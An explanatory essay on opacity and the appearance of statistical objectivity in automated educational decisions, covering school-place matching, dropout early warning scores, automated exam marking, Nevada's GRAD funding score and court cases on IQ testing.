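# Opacity and Statistical Authority in Automated Educational Decisions

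## What are automated decision systems in education?

An automated decision system is a formula or computer model that makes a decision about a person or school, or produces a score for someone to consider when making one. Education authorities, schools and colleges use them to assign school places, identify pupils who may need help, mark exams, sort applications, rate teachers and look for cheating. The definition is deliberately broad, covering both a program that assigns a child to a school without an official reviewing the case and a risk score that a counsellor reads and then ignores.

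### Six uses

Some automated decision systems allocate school places. In New York City, families list programmes in order of preference, and a matching procedure tries to give each child the highest choice possible. According to New York City Public Schools' *The Match*, the result depends on the family's list, the number of seats, the child's priority group at each programme, and the programme's admissions method. Everyone in a programme's first priority group gets an offer before anyone in the second. If a group has more applicants than seats and the programme doesn't consider academic records, random numbers determine who gets an offer. Gothenburg also placed pupils by computer in 2020, using a system that measured their journeys to school in straight lines, even across a river.

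An early warning system estimates each student's risk of a bad outcome, such as leaving school without a diploma, so that staff can intervene before it happens. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) cites a US federal survey in which 52% of respondents had some form of early warning system by the 2014–15 school year.

Texas uses a machine to mark written answers in its state STAAR tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes a scoring engine trained on answers people have already scored. Before the agency uses it on a question, the engine's scores must match those of human scorers as often as human scorers match one another. The engine then gives every English-language answer a first score. At least a quarter of the answers go on to a person, as do any that the engine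 scores with low confidence, and the person's score is the one used. Automated systems can also standardise grades, which is separate from marking. A formula adjusts results so that a grade means the same from school to school. England used one in 2020 after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic.

Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, and two people used to score each applicant's essays. Starting with the 2025–26 round, a large language model, a program trained on vast quantities of text to process it, has replaced one of them. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) present the model as a check on the human score. A second person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, and only admissions staff decide whom to admit.

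Teachers get scores too. The Tennessee Department of Education's *Teacher Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a rating scheme that began in 2011, in which growth in pupils' test scores made up 25 to 35% of a teacher's rating and classroom observation 50 to 60%. The state made the ratings a factor in tenure, promotion and layoffs. This kind of growth measure, called a value-added score, compares pupils' results with a model's predictions and attributes the difference to the teacher.

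A score comes closest to an accusation when it is used to detect misconduct. Exam-supervision software may watch candidates through their webcams and report whatever looks suspicious. *Algorithms can decide your marks, your work prospects and your financial security*, from the University of Technology Sydney, gives some online exam supervision as an example of algorithms that take the human out of the loop.

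### Rules, estimated weights and learned models

Systems with the same purpose can work quite differently. New York's match runs on fixed rules in which officials decided which groups take priority, and the program does not learn from past cases. *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes hand-made rule and point systems, where people deliberate over which categories should count, from predictive algorithms, which derive their weights from historical data to predict a chosen outcome as well as possible.

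In a statistical model, people still choose the inputs and the shape of the equation, but a computer estimates from past records how much each input should count. Value-added scores come from models like this. The Texas Education Agency's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024) describes one such model, a regression, which is an equation that relates an outcome to a set of inputs. The equation gives each pupil an expected score, and "growth" is the difference between the pupil's actual and expected scores.

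Learned models leave more to the computer. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations with many adjustable weights, and training sets all the weights. A large language model is a very big neural network for text. People don't choose which features of an essay such a model responds to, and they can't simply read them off the weights. Wisconsin's early warning system also belongs in this group, because the state's Department of Public Instruction built it to try dozens of machine-learning methods and keep whichever predicted dropout best.

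The boundary between estimated and learned models is soft. Gillani, Eynon and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education*, treat linear regression as a classic form of machine learning and argue that many neural networks operate in fundamentally similar ways. Training compares the model's predictions with known outcomes and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. The practical difference lies in what a person can make of the result, since a regression with five weights fits on an index card. Researchers have been moving away from the index card. McConvey, Guha and Kuzminykh (2023), in *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education*, reviewed 62 papers that proposed algorithms for universities and found a drift from rules towards neural networks and language processing, at some cost in interpretability. (Their sample covers published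 designs, which may not match what universities had installed.)

Simple automated systems warrant suspicion as well as the newest models, because opacity does not require a complicated model. A decision is opaque when the people it affects cannot find out how it was made, whatever the reason. England's 2020 grades and Gothenburg's placements came from formulas with no machine learning. Houston's teachers went to court over value-added scores, which were calculated with a statistical formula that a vendor held as its property. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how the vendor calculated a score or verify it.

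Scoring errors can also occur outside an automated scoring engine. In 2026 Texas gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils after its annual review of test scores, which lifted the official ratings of nine schools and five districts. The credit was for short typed responses that did not fit the original scoring rules. None of them had gone through the scoring engine, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). An official gave the example of a pupil who types "ferst" when the right answer is "first".

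### One pupil's risk score

Suppose a 13-year-old called Dana. Last year she missed 18 days of school, changed school once and earned a grade average of 2.0 on a four-point scale. Her district uses a small statistical model with three inputs. The computer has worked through the records of earlier cohorts, whose outcomes the district knows, and produced these weights (all the numbers are invented):

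z = −1.0 + 0.06 × days absent + 0.7 × school moves − 0.8 × grade average

Dana's total is −1.0 + 1.08 + 0.7 − 1.6 = −0.82. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts a total z into a probability. For Dana, the model estimates a 31% risk of leaving without a diploma.

That figure describes a group. Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explained the state's own score in the same way: a pupil with 60 out of 100 had data very similar to those of earlier pupils, 60% of whom graduated on schedule. Dana's score does not reflect why she missed 18 days, so absences for an operation count the same as absences from a loss of interest. Absence is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something no one can measure directly, in this case her attachment to school. A proxy can also stand in for a characteristic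 left out of the model, as a postcode may for family income. Some proxies are only loosely connected to what they stand in for. For example, Tennessee teachers whose subjects had no state test historically received the growth score of their whole school.

Someone must set a threshold before a predicted probability can determine a decision. Dana's district flags every pupil whose risk is 25% or above, including her. Had she not changed school, her risk would have been 18% and she would not have been flagged. Wisconsin's model used more than 40 inputs, including race and family income, to predict a pupil's chance of graduating on time, so higher scores meant lower risk. The threshold was 78.5, though schools could use a different one, and a pupil counted as high-risk only if the score plus its margin of error fell below it. Dana would have scored 69 there, which is high-risk with a margin of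 5 but moderate with a margin of 12. The same dashboard showed these predictions alongside attendance ratings based on a fixed rule, under which 12.5 to 20 days' absence meant moderate risk.

Some flags will be wrong. Take 1,000 pupils in Dana's district, of whom 100 would leave without a diploma if nobody stepped in:

| | Would leave without a diploma | Would graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 |
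| Not flagged | 40 | 760 |

The 140 are false alarms and the 40 are missed cases. The false alarm rate is the share of pupils without the predicted problem whom the system flags, which is 140 of 900, or about 16%. The miss rate is the share of pupils with the problem whom the system fails to flag, which is 40 of 100, or 40%. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged pupils who would have graduated anyway, which is 140 of 200, or 70%.

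In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues found that 70% of the high-risk group graduated on time, compared with nearly 97% of the low-risk group. Some of the high-risk pupils may have graduated because a school helped them, so it doesn't follow that 70% were flagged by mistake.

If the district lowers its threshold, it will miss fewer pupils and raise more false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to an unneeded offer of tutoring, but it may do a lot if it leads to an unfounded report of cheating. Both error rates can also differ between groups of pupils. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) discusses this kind of inequity.

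The model plays no part in what happens next. Dana may get a tutor, a phone call home, or nothing. Wisconsin recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically collect data on what they did. Perdomo and colleagues estimated that a high-risk label raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the labels may have helped or made no difference. The state withdrew the scores in October 2023.

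### Seeing a result, understanding it and challenging it

Dana's parents might ask the district for three things that are easy to confuse. Transparency is disclosure about a system, from the fact that it exists to its rules, data, code and results. The district would provide some by publishing the formula above. An individual explanation is an account of why the system produced this result for this person. In Dana's case, it would say that her change of school raised her risk above the cutoff. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision, or the system behind it, and have an error corrected. If the register shows 18 absences and the true number is eight, her risk should be 19% and she should not be on the list. Even with the formula and an explanation, her parents would still need someone to correct the register and run the score again.

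People may not even learn that a system exists until it is already in use. Applicants to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill learned from a student newspaper in January 2025 that the university was using AI to evaluate the grammar and style of their essays. Gecker (2025) reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout* that the university updated its admissions website after the criticism.

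Proposals for reform often include human review and audits. In a human review, a person with the authority to change an automated result checks it. Texas parents can get one by asking their district to request a rescore, for a fee that the state waives if the score changes. In an audit, a system's owner or an outsider systematically tests its accuracy and its effects on different groups. A reviewer might correct Dana's result, but it would take an audit to establish that the model is wrong more often about pupils who move house. The Houston teachers' lawsuit ended in a settlement in which, according to the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge those scores.

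Legitimacy has two senses here. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker deserves to be accepted. The second sense is whether acceptance is justified, which depends on factors such as how accurate the procedure is, where its errors fall and whether the people it harms have a remedy. Dana's parents could trust a bad score or reject a sound one, and their belief would have practical effects either way. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites research connecting people's sense of fair procedure with the perceived legitimacy of government action and with compliance.

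Statistical objectivity is the quality people credit to a procedure because it follows fixed numerical rules and leaves no room for personal favour. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, appealed to a similar idea when he told Gecker that the AI "doesn't get grumpy". Critics' central claim is that opacity and the appearance of objectivity together protect biased results from challenge, because people cannot see how a result was produced and its numerical form gives them little reason to ask. On the role of objectivity, Johnson and Zhang quote the sociologists Hirschman and Bosk, who wrote earlier of an "appearance of objectivity that insulates controversial decisions". Johnson and Zhang add that sociologists often repeat this idea but that it had largely gone untested.

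The claim could be wrong in several ways. People may not see an algorithm as more objective than a teacher or counsellor. They may see it as more objective at first, but turn against it when they hear that it is biased. Or they may object from the start and still lose because they cannot see enough of the system to prove an error. Opacity would then protect the result even if people had no faith in numbers.

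## Why is it hard to see how these systems reach their results?

Opacity has several causes, and removing one can leave the others in place. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016). An organisation may keep its method secret to protect a product or to stop people gaming it. Houston's teacher ratings were opaque for this reason. A method may also be public but understandable only to people trained in code or statistics. Texas publishes the regression it uses to measure pupils' growth, but a parent unfamiliar with regression will learn little from it.

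Burrell's remaining cause is particular to machine learning, where a model can combine its inputs in ways that do not match how people reason. Her example was a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might recognise an 8 by its two loops. Burrell had the network's code and could display its weights, but the patterns its inner units had learned matched no loop, bar or stroke a person would look for. A court order to hand over a vendor's formula won't help much if the vendor's own engineers cannot explain how the model reaches its results.

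### What experts can see in a marking system

The extent of this last problem depends on the type of model. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that England's exams regulator Ofqual published in January 2026, Williamson compared four types of automated marker. In a feature-based engine, people choose measurable features of an answer, such as the range of its vocabulary, and the computer learns from human-marked answers how much each should count. A deep neural network also learns from marked answers but finds its own features. The other two types start from a large language model. Developers either fine-tune it, which means training it further on marked answers, or give it the mark scheme and ask for a mark.

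| | Feature-based engine | Neural network | Fine-tuned language model | Language model given a mark scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert fully interpret how it produces a mark? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does it mark on features relevant to what the exam tests? | Designers control this | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
| Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
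| Do its builders control the training data? | Fully | Fully | Only the fine-tuning data | No |
| Where could it pick up bias? | Human marks | Human marks | Human marks and other training data | Other training data |

The "yes" at the top left needs qualifying. Williamson's illustration of a feature-based engine has 1,500 language variables, so a specialist could trace a mark through it but a candidate could not. The designers may also include answer length because it improves agreement with human markers, even if the exam is not meant to reward length. An outsider with the list of features could still spot that choice and object to it.

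Unlike a plain neural network, a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Williamson cites research in which this happened even at the setting meant to suppress randomness, and providers may update a model without announcing it. If a candidate disputes a mark of 11, a second run might give 12 without explaining either mark. The reasoning steps that these models print do not necessarily reflect the process that produced the answer. Williamson warns that separate tools for explaining models can also mislead, including saliency analysis, which estimates how much each part of an input affected the result.

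An engine can be easy to inspect and still mark badly, and the working paper treats the reliability of all four types as a question for testing. General-purpose language models are the hardest type to inspect, but they are also the most convenient for exams in England because, unlike dedicated engines, they don't need to be trained on a stock of marked answers. Exam boards there seldom have such a stock, since they write new papers for each session and rarely try out questions in advance. Ofqual's rules do not currently allow AI to be the sole marker.

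### Exam security and other people's data

Some secrecy protects the exam. A testing body that reuses its questions cannot publish them without helping future candidates. England largely avoids this problem by writing new papers and publishing the old ones, but an automated marker would bring part of it back. If candidates learned that longer answers scored higher, they would pad their answers, and Williamson lists this sort of gaming among the risks of AI marking. The makers of exam-supervision software have a similar reason not to publish exactly what triggers a report of cheating, but this keeps the information from innocent students as well as guilty ones.

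In other cases the rules are public and simple, and people still cannot check their own results. Suppose a New York school programme has 100 seats. All 60 applicants in the first priority group get offers, and 200 in the second group compete for the other 40 seats by random number. To verify her result, a girl in the second group who missed out would need to know the priority groups and random numbers of the other 259 applicants, and which of them had taken a place at a school they preferred. The city can hardly give her other families' lists of preferred schools. A college's ranking also depends on how others do, so it can drop ten places in a year when nothing about the college changed, because others improved.

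Burrell's three causes don't quite cover this case. The method is neither secret nor especially complicated, but even a good statistician could not reconstruct the result from the girl's file alone. Someone with access to everyone's records would have to check it for her.

### Who knew what at one Canadian college

Opacity can also build up inside an institution, as each office passes a number to the next without the knowledge needed to judge it. McConvey and Guha (2024), in *This is not a data problem*, traced this at Centennial College, a public college in Ontario. From May to August 2023 McConvey, who worked there full-time, interviewed 33 people, including six data analysts, two vice-presidents, three professors, one adviser and four students. She also observed a session on data and reviewed documents that staff shared. McConvey and Guha then coded the transcripts for themes, first without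 a fixed scheme and then with an existing framework that separates human discretion, bureaucratic process and algorithmic decisions.

The college had an early warning system that estimated each student's chance of finishing the programme and sorted students into red, yellow and green. Advisers saw the colour but not the probability. One data scientist built the models using DataRobot, a commercial product that fills gaps in the data, trains many models and recommends one. The data scientist said that the details of those algorithms were "not directly visible to us", and would tell McConvey only that the model's accuracy was "more than half".

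People further from the model's development knew less about it. A director whose team used the scores did not know how they were checked for bias but trusted that the data office was doing so. McConvey and Guha found no bias checks beyond whatever DataRobot did automatically. The director thought her team owned the project and the data office owned the mathematics, which left it unclear who would answer for a bad score. Professors supplied the grades for some versions of the model but had no part in designing it, and those interviewed did not know which data systems the college used. Students did not know they had been assigned a colour, so they could not dispute it.

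For applicants who had not yet started, the strongest predictor was a combination of age, programme and the season in which they applied. Nobody could tell the advisers why that combination mattered. A student marked red because her grades are falling needs different help from one marked red because she applied for a winter start, but the colour doesn't show advisers which reason applies. The advising team built its own dashboard to investigate the causes. Its staff had years of experience and their own rules of thumb for spotting students in trouble, but they did not reject the model. The director said it was "hard to argue with" the ten years of data behind the finding.

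McConvey and Guha studied one college and caution that their findings may not generalise to others. They did not test the data or the models, so their finding that staff lacked a way to detect bias is much better supported than their argument that the system worsens inequality. They also argue that the scores shifted power from teachers and advisers to the college's business division, which controlled the data. This argument rests on their interpretation of interviews, though it fits the details about who could see what.

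### Nevada's "at-risk" score

Several of these causes came together in Nevada, where a company's score began to decide which pupils would bring their schools extra money. The state pays a base amount for every pupil and a supplement for those it classes as "at risk". It used to count children who qualified for free or reduced-price school meals. It now counts the fifth of pupils who most need extra help to graduate, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*. To identify them, the state turned to Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company whose software every Nevada district already used for its records. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) describes Nevada as the first US state to put a machine-learning measure of need into its funding formula.

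The company's model estimates each pupil's chance of graduating and converts it to a "GRAD score" between 50 and 150. *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) reports that the model uses 75 factors, including test scores, household size, recorded misbehaviour and how often pupils and parents log in to the school's platform. On 1 October each year, the state finds the score that marks off the lowest fifth and counts pupils at or below it as at risk. These pupils do not get the supplement if the state already funds them as English learners or for special education.

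The number of pupils who qualified their schools for the supplement fell by more than three quarters. Lieberman reports a drop from 288,000 to 63,000 in a year. A Nevada Department of Education table shows a drop from 271,618 to 63,049. Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group that opposed the change, explains in *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students* that the 271,618 figure excludes pupils with another supplement.

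Although fewer pupils were funded, the same state table shows total at-risk funding rising from $67 million before the change to $198 million after it, or from about $246 to $3,138 per pupil. Washoe County, which includes Reno, went from 17,991 funded pupils to 4,912, but its allocation rose from $4.3 million to $15.4 million before falling to $10.4 million a year later. Some schools lost heavily from the start, even at the higher per-pupil rate. Lieberman reports that a group of three charter schools, where almost all pupils were poor or learning English, went from roughly 1,700 at-risk pupils to 45.

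District officials could look up any pupil's score in real time. The company cited this access when it rejected the charge of secrecy, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* (2025). The list of 75 factors also became public, but the weights stayed secret. A principal could learn that a pupil had a score of 70 and that attendance was one of the factors, but not whether attendance was the reason for the score. The Nevada Independent reported that this made it hard to choose the right help for a pupil. It also reported that some principals did not know what the 75 factors were, and so might not have been entering the data the scores depended on.

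Much of what outsiders know about the model came out when the state's Commission on School Funding questioned the company in February 2024, by which time the score was already determining budgets. The Nevada Department of Education's *Summary Minutes of the Commission Meeting* (2024) record several disclosures:

- The model compared pupils with others in their school, district and postcode, as well as across the state. A child's score thus depended partly on her neighbours.
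- Race and gender were among the inputs. A company representative said they were predictive only "in a very small degree".
- The scale stretched differences at the bottom and squeezed them at the top, so ten points meant much more between 50 and 60 than between 130 and 140.
- The 20% line was the software's initial display setting. The company regarded the choice of cutoff as a matter for each state or district.
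- Parents had no view of the score.

Dusty Casey, a commissioner, ran a school of almost 800 pupils. Only three of them qualified, in a count that lags by a year, and all three had since left. He suspected that the number was low partly because of what his staff recorded. The model counts negative behaviour, so a school that deals with a quarrel informally may appear to have less need than one that logs a detention. The company replied that it could not control the quality of the data districts entered.

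Even the published accuracy figure was hard to interpret. Lieberman reports the company's claim that its predictions were right roughly 95% of the time. This probably comes from the 94.7% given in the minutes for a ranking measure called AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pupil who graduated had a higher score than a randomly chosen pupil who did not. It does not measure the share of pupils below Nevada's line who would have failed to graduate, which is closer to what a school losing money would want to know. The company calculated the AUC from its 30 years of records and said it could also supply its results for each grade.

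The state's defence of the score had some merit. Under a federal programme, many schools can give free meals to everyone, and officials expected the old measure to cover 380,000 pupils the following year, more than 78% of the total. Megan Peterson, the deputy superintendent in charge of funding, told Lieberman that $200 per pupil buys no services. The score at least identified individual children whom a school could help. In an analysis commissioned by the state, Tanner and colleagues found that 96% of the pupils it identified were also eligible for free or cheap meals. They also found that 60% of the identified pupils scored at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of other pupils.

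One commissioner, Paul Johnson, argued for accepting opacity. He said he could not explain his district's actuarial study to his own board and did not need to, because a qualified actuary had done it by tested methods. On that view, Nevada's schools needed an independent expert to vouch for the score but did not need to see the weights. This is a reasonable standard, but the evidence then available did not meet it. An academic who reviewed the company's 2019 technical paper for Lieberman found the approach largely sound, but was judging a description of the model rather than the model itself. Tanner and colleagues later compared the flagged pupils with other measures of need, but when they argued that the score targeted money more precisely, they assumed that it predicted graduation accurately.

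Their analysis also shows that between 2022–23 and 2023–24, when the old measure was no longer part of the comparison, 16,984 pupils (27% of the original group) lost at-risk status because of their scores and 19,055 (30%) gained it. Had the state instead counted pupils who qualify for free meals automatically through other welfare programmes, the figures would have been 12% and 9%. A pupil may drop off the list because she is doing better, because other pupils did worse (the cutoff is always set at the lowest fifth), because her school changed what it recorded, or because the company's roughly annual retraining altered the model. Without the model's weights, her school cannot tell which of these happened.

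The effect of race on the score was also hard to see. According to Tanner and colleagues, the score placed 46% of Black pupils and 9% of white pupils in the at-risk group in 2023–24. The company, which has since removed race and gender from the model, said their effect was small. If so, most of the gap came from other factors, but nobody outside the company could check. In August 2025 a subcommittee of the State Board of Education still listed transparency for further review, according to the Nevada Department of Education (2025), and it took no formal action.

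### Are human decisions any clearer?

Teachers' judgements are also hard to inspect, so anyone who demands a full account of every automated mark is asking for more than an examiner can provide. Williamson notes that people in general cannot fully and faithfully describe how they reach decisions, and that examiners sometimes rely on an internal sense of what a good answer looks like rather than on the written criteria alone. In England a second marker is unlikely to check any particular script. At Centennial the advisers' old rules of thumb were informal too, and there is no sign that students knew them any better than they knew the colours.

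A human examiner understands what she reads, so she can respond to objections. If a colleague points out that a paragraph answers the question in unusual words, she can reread it and change the mark. She may partly invent her reasons afterwards, but others can still check them against the script. This helps candidates less in practice, because they rarely get to speak to their examiner. They depend instead on a mark scheme, training to a common standard, and statistical monitoring of her marks. These safeguards make her work accountable without revealing how she thinks, and an exam board could set up similar ones for a machine.

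Scale is a more obvious difference. A counsellor with a mistaken idea of who is at risk affects only her own pupils, and other counsellors may not share her mistake, whereas Nevada uses one model for about 485,000 pupils. Similarly, when markers err independently, some of their errors cancel out over several papers, but a fault in a single marking engine recurs in every script that triggers it. The public may also judge the two kinds of error differently. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton's observation that people tolerate random error in marking more readily than bias, because random error favours no one. A language model that gives different marks on different runs would have some of both kinds of error.

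Uniformity does, however, make a model easier to examine than a person, even when nobody can read its weights, provided that its owner lets someone run it. An auditor with access to Nevada's original model could have entered two invented pupils who differed only in race, compared their scores, and repeated the test a million times. A counsellor could not be tested that many times, and she might change her answers if she guessed the purpose. In Nevada, a private company owned the model, and the schools could see only the scores.

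## Why do statistical procedures look neutral?

Staff at Centennial College deferred to a model they could not inspect, partly because it drew on ten years of data. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued 2020), the historian Theodore Porter offered a political explanation for this kind of deference. He argued that officials adopt numerical rules when outsiders distrust their personal judgement, because a rule seems to leave no room for favour. The usual explanation is that other fields copied the use of numbers from physics and chemistry because it worked so well there.

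One of Theodore Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936 the law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. The Corps calculated these loosely until railways, electricity companies and rival federal agencies began to attack its figures, and then it wrote stricter and stricter rules for calculating a benefit. People with secure authority relied more on their own judgment. France's elite state engineers calculated a great deal but kept the final decision for themselves, and British actuaries in the 1850s told Parliament that no formula could replace an experienced actuary. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) summarises the argument that rigorous procedures spread because the public distrusted certain professions, not because the procedures gave better results.

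The size of the audience also matters. In *Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter argued that unwritten know-how works best in close-knit groups, while explicit, impersonal rules suit a large public of strangers. Parents may believe a head teacher with 80 pupils who says "I know this child", but a state official responsible for hundreds of thousands of pupils can't say that. Porter's history explains why the official would want a formula, but it doesn't show that the formula is accurate or that parents will find it convincing.

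Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, also historians of science, described the ideal behind such rules in *Objectivity* (2007). Eighteenth-century makers of scientific atlases drew ideal specimens, correcting the flaws of any particular plant or skeleton. In the nineteenth century many scientists came to see this correction as a vice and tried to let an instrument or a fixed procedure make the record, an ideal Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity. The British physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical shapes and dismissing the ragged ones as accidents, but when he photographed splashes in 1894, he found that the ragged ones were normal.

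The camera improved Worthington's images by keeping his taste for symmetry out of them. Mechanical objectivity restrains the observer, but it does not ensure that the observer is looking at the right thing. A faithful photograph of an unusual specimen will still mislead anyone who takes it for a typical one. Similarly, a fixed scoring rule limits what an official can do, but it does not ensure that the score measures what it should.

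Examinations looked objective long before computers marked them. The French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron argued in *Reproduction* (1970) that this apparent objectivity makes inherited advantage look like merit. Educated families pass on a way of speaking, a stock of references and an ease with abstract talk. Schools reward these things without teaching them to everyone. An anonymous exam then tests all candidates under identical conditions, and the results are recorded as a measure of each person's own talent or effort. Even those who fail may well accept this explanation. The exam also draws attention to the difference between those who pass and those who fail, and away from the working-class pupils who left school before they could sit it.

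This can happen even when no examiner cheats, so stricter marking won't prevent it. The argument is most persuasive for exams that reward polish and weaker for exams that test a skill the job requires. For example, a nurse who cannot calculate a dose is dangerous whatever her upbringing.

### Intelligence tests in two courts

Alfred Binet devised the first usable intelligence test in Paris in 1905 to find children who needed help, and he protested against treating the result as a fixed quantity. Lewis Terman of Stanford University adapted the test for Americans in 1916 and treated the score as fixed. The scores made his opinions look like measurements when he wrote that low intelligence was very common among Black and Mexican families, that it seemed to be racial, and that schools should put such children in separate classes.

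For decades, California ran separate classes for children it labelled "educable mentally retarded", then the official term. The classes taught hygiene, social adjustment and simple job skills, with little academic work. In one city that a researcher studied, fewer than a fifth of the children ever returned to an ordinary classroom. In 1976–77, Black children made up 10% of California's pupils and 25% of those in the classes. Black families in San Francisco had sued in 1971. In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), the federal judge Robert Peckham ruled for them and barred the state from using IQ tests to place Black children in these classes without the court's approval.

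The arithmetic of the cutoff explains much of the dispute. Test designers choose and scale their questions so that scores form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. From 1970 California applied the same cutoff to every child, normally allowing a placement only if the child scored at least two standard deviations below average, at about 70. Roughly 2% of all children score that low. Black children scored one standard deviation lower than white children on average, so the cutoff was only about one standard deviation below Black children's average, and some 15% of them fell under it.

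The state had chosen its tests casually. In the summer of 1969, a state consultant with no expertise in IQ testing wrote to about 100 school psychologists and county offices, received about 28 replies, and listed mainly the tests that the respondents already used. The State Board of Education approved the list. One member said the board assumed that experts had chosen the tests and considered cultural bias. Peckham found that neither was true. He also heard that test designers had revised an earlier version of the Stanford-Binet, the descendant of Terman's test, because boys and girls scored differently, but had never done the same for Black and white children. In effect, the designers had assumed that the racial gap, unlike the gap between the sexes, reflected a real difference between the children rather than a fault in the test.

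Once a child had a score, it tended to outweigh everything else in the file. State law also required psychologists to look at a child's development, background and everyday behaviour. When a state team sampled 47 files in San Francisco, it found an IQ score in 46 of them, a developmental history in 35 and a request for information about everyday behaviour in 23. A former director of special education in Berkeley testified that there was "a magic" to the IQ test that teachers had absorbed in their training. Peckham wrote of "the lure of the single, seemingly precise and objective measure".

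His ruling depended on validation, meaning evidence that a test suits the purpose it is used for. For Black children, he concluded, validation "has been assumed, not established". One study had compared scores with later classroom grades and found a correlation of 0.46 for white children and 0.20 for Black children, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks because, as an expert for the state pointed out, Black children's scores were less spread out, and a narrower spread lowers a correlation even if the test works equally well. More direct evidence of misplacement came from a child psychiatrist, who told the court that a fuller assessment would show that more than half of the Black children whom schools classed as mildly retarded were not.

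Nine months later, in *Parents in Action on Special Education v. Hannon* (*PASE*, 1980), another federal judge, John Grady, heard several of the same experts discuss the same tests and reached the opposite result. Chicago's schools were 62% Black, and its classes for the "educable mentally handicapped" were 82% Black. Grady wrote that no expert on either side had impressed him enough to rely on. He read the tests himself and went through the questions and accepted answers at length in his opinion.

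Grady found nine of the several hundred questions on three tests biased or suspect enough to drop. One asked what the stomach does. A witness for the families said that many Black children answer "It growls" because they come from homes without enough food. Another question showed small children two faces and asked which was prettier. Grady thought that so few questions would almost never change a placement, especially as a teacher, a psychologist and a staff conference all took part in the decision. In a sample of Chicago records, 56% of the children who scored between 65 and 69 had gone into the special classes, so a low score alone did not determine placement.

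He also answered the point about boys and girls. A 1942 study had found sex differences on about 30 items of the Stanford-Binet, half favouring each sex, so designers could remove or balance them. Black children's average was lower on every item, so applying the same remedy to race would have eliminated the entire test.

Grady's method had a serious weakness, because a reader can spot an odd question but can't tell by reading it how children respond to it. A better check is to compare Black and white children with the same total score and see whether one group misses a particular question more often. Both judges complained that nobody had thoroughly studied the answers to individual questions. Even that comparison would miss a bias that affected every question equally, because the total score would be biased too.

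Although their rulings differed, both judges accepted that IQ tests do not measure innate intelligence, and neither attributed the racial gap to genes. Peckham required California to prove that the tests worked for Black children, while Grady required the families to prove that they did not. With so little research available, whichever side had to supply the proof was likely to lose. When a numerical procedure looks neutral, a court or school board may presume that it is fair, and the people it harms then have to prove otherwise. An appeals court upheld California's ban in 1984, but Mr Bersoff, a specialist in the field, thought the decision left open how schools may use tests, according to Education Week (1984).

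Porter's argument fits the Chicago psychologists well. They defended the IQ score as relatively objective and feared having to make largely subjective assessments without it. Yet the score had not protected the two girls named in the case, who both had normal intelligence and specific learning disabilities. When a psychologist retested them for the lawsuit, their results varied across the parts of the test. This pattern suggests a learning disability, but it is not visible in the total score.

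### When a number protects a decision

Not every number has this protective effect. In *Standardizing Biases* (2020), the sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Emily Bosk compared two "selection devices", their term for a test or form that assigns a score, together with a rule that turns the score into a decision. Child-protection agencies use one of them to estimate the risk that a family will abuse or neglect a child again, adding up points for things such as earlier complaints and the number of children at home. The University of Michigan used the other to admit undergraduates from 1998 to 2003. Applicants needed about 100 points, and could receive 20 for belonging to an under-represented minority, 10 for living in Michigan and 4 for a family tie to the university.

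Supporters of both tools hoped to reduce racial inequality. More than 30 US states adopted the child-protection tool with almost no political resistance, although the only two independent evaluations that Hirschman and Bosk could find reported no reduction in racial disparities. Michigan's tool helped raise the Black share of its entering class to almost 10%, but the Supreme Court struck the tool down.

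Hirschman and Bosk trace the difference to prediction. The weights in the child-protection tool came from data on past cases, so its supporters could defend them as findings. Michigan had chosen its weights to serve several aims, and could not point to data showing that minority status was worth 20 points rather than 15. The phrase "20 points" came up 19 times when the justices heard the case. On this account, a formula protects a contested decision best when its weights appear to have been found in data rather than chosen by a committee.

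Two cases cannot settle this, and these two differed in another important way. Michigan's legal problem was that it openly awarded points for race, and a formula that predicted graduation might also have lost in court if it gave weight to race. Visibility probably mattered too, since anyone could read Michigan's 20 points on a single page, while the weights in Nevada's at-risk score were secret.

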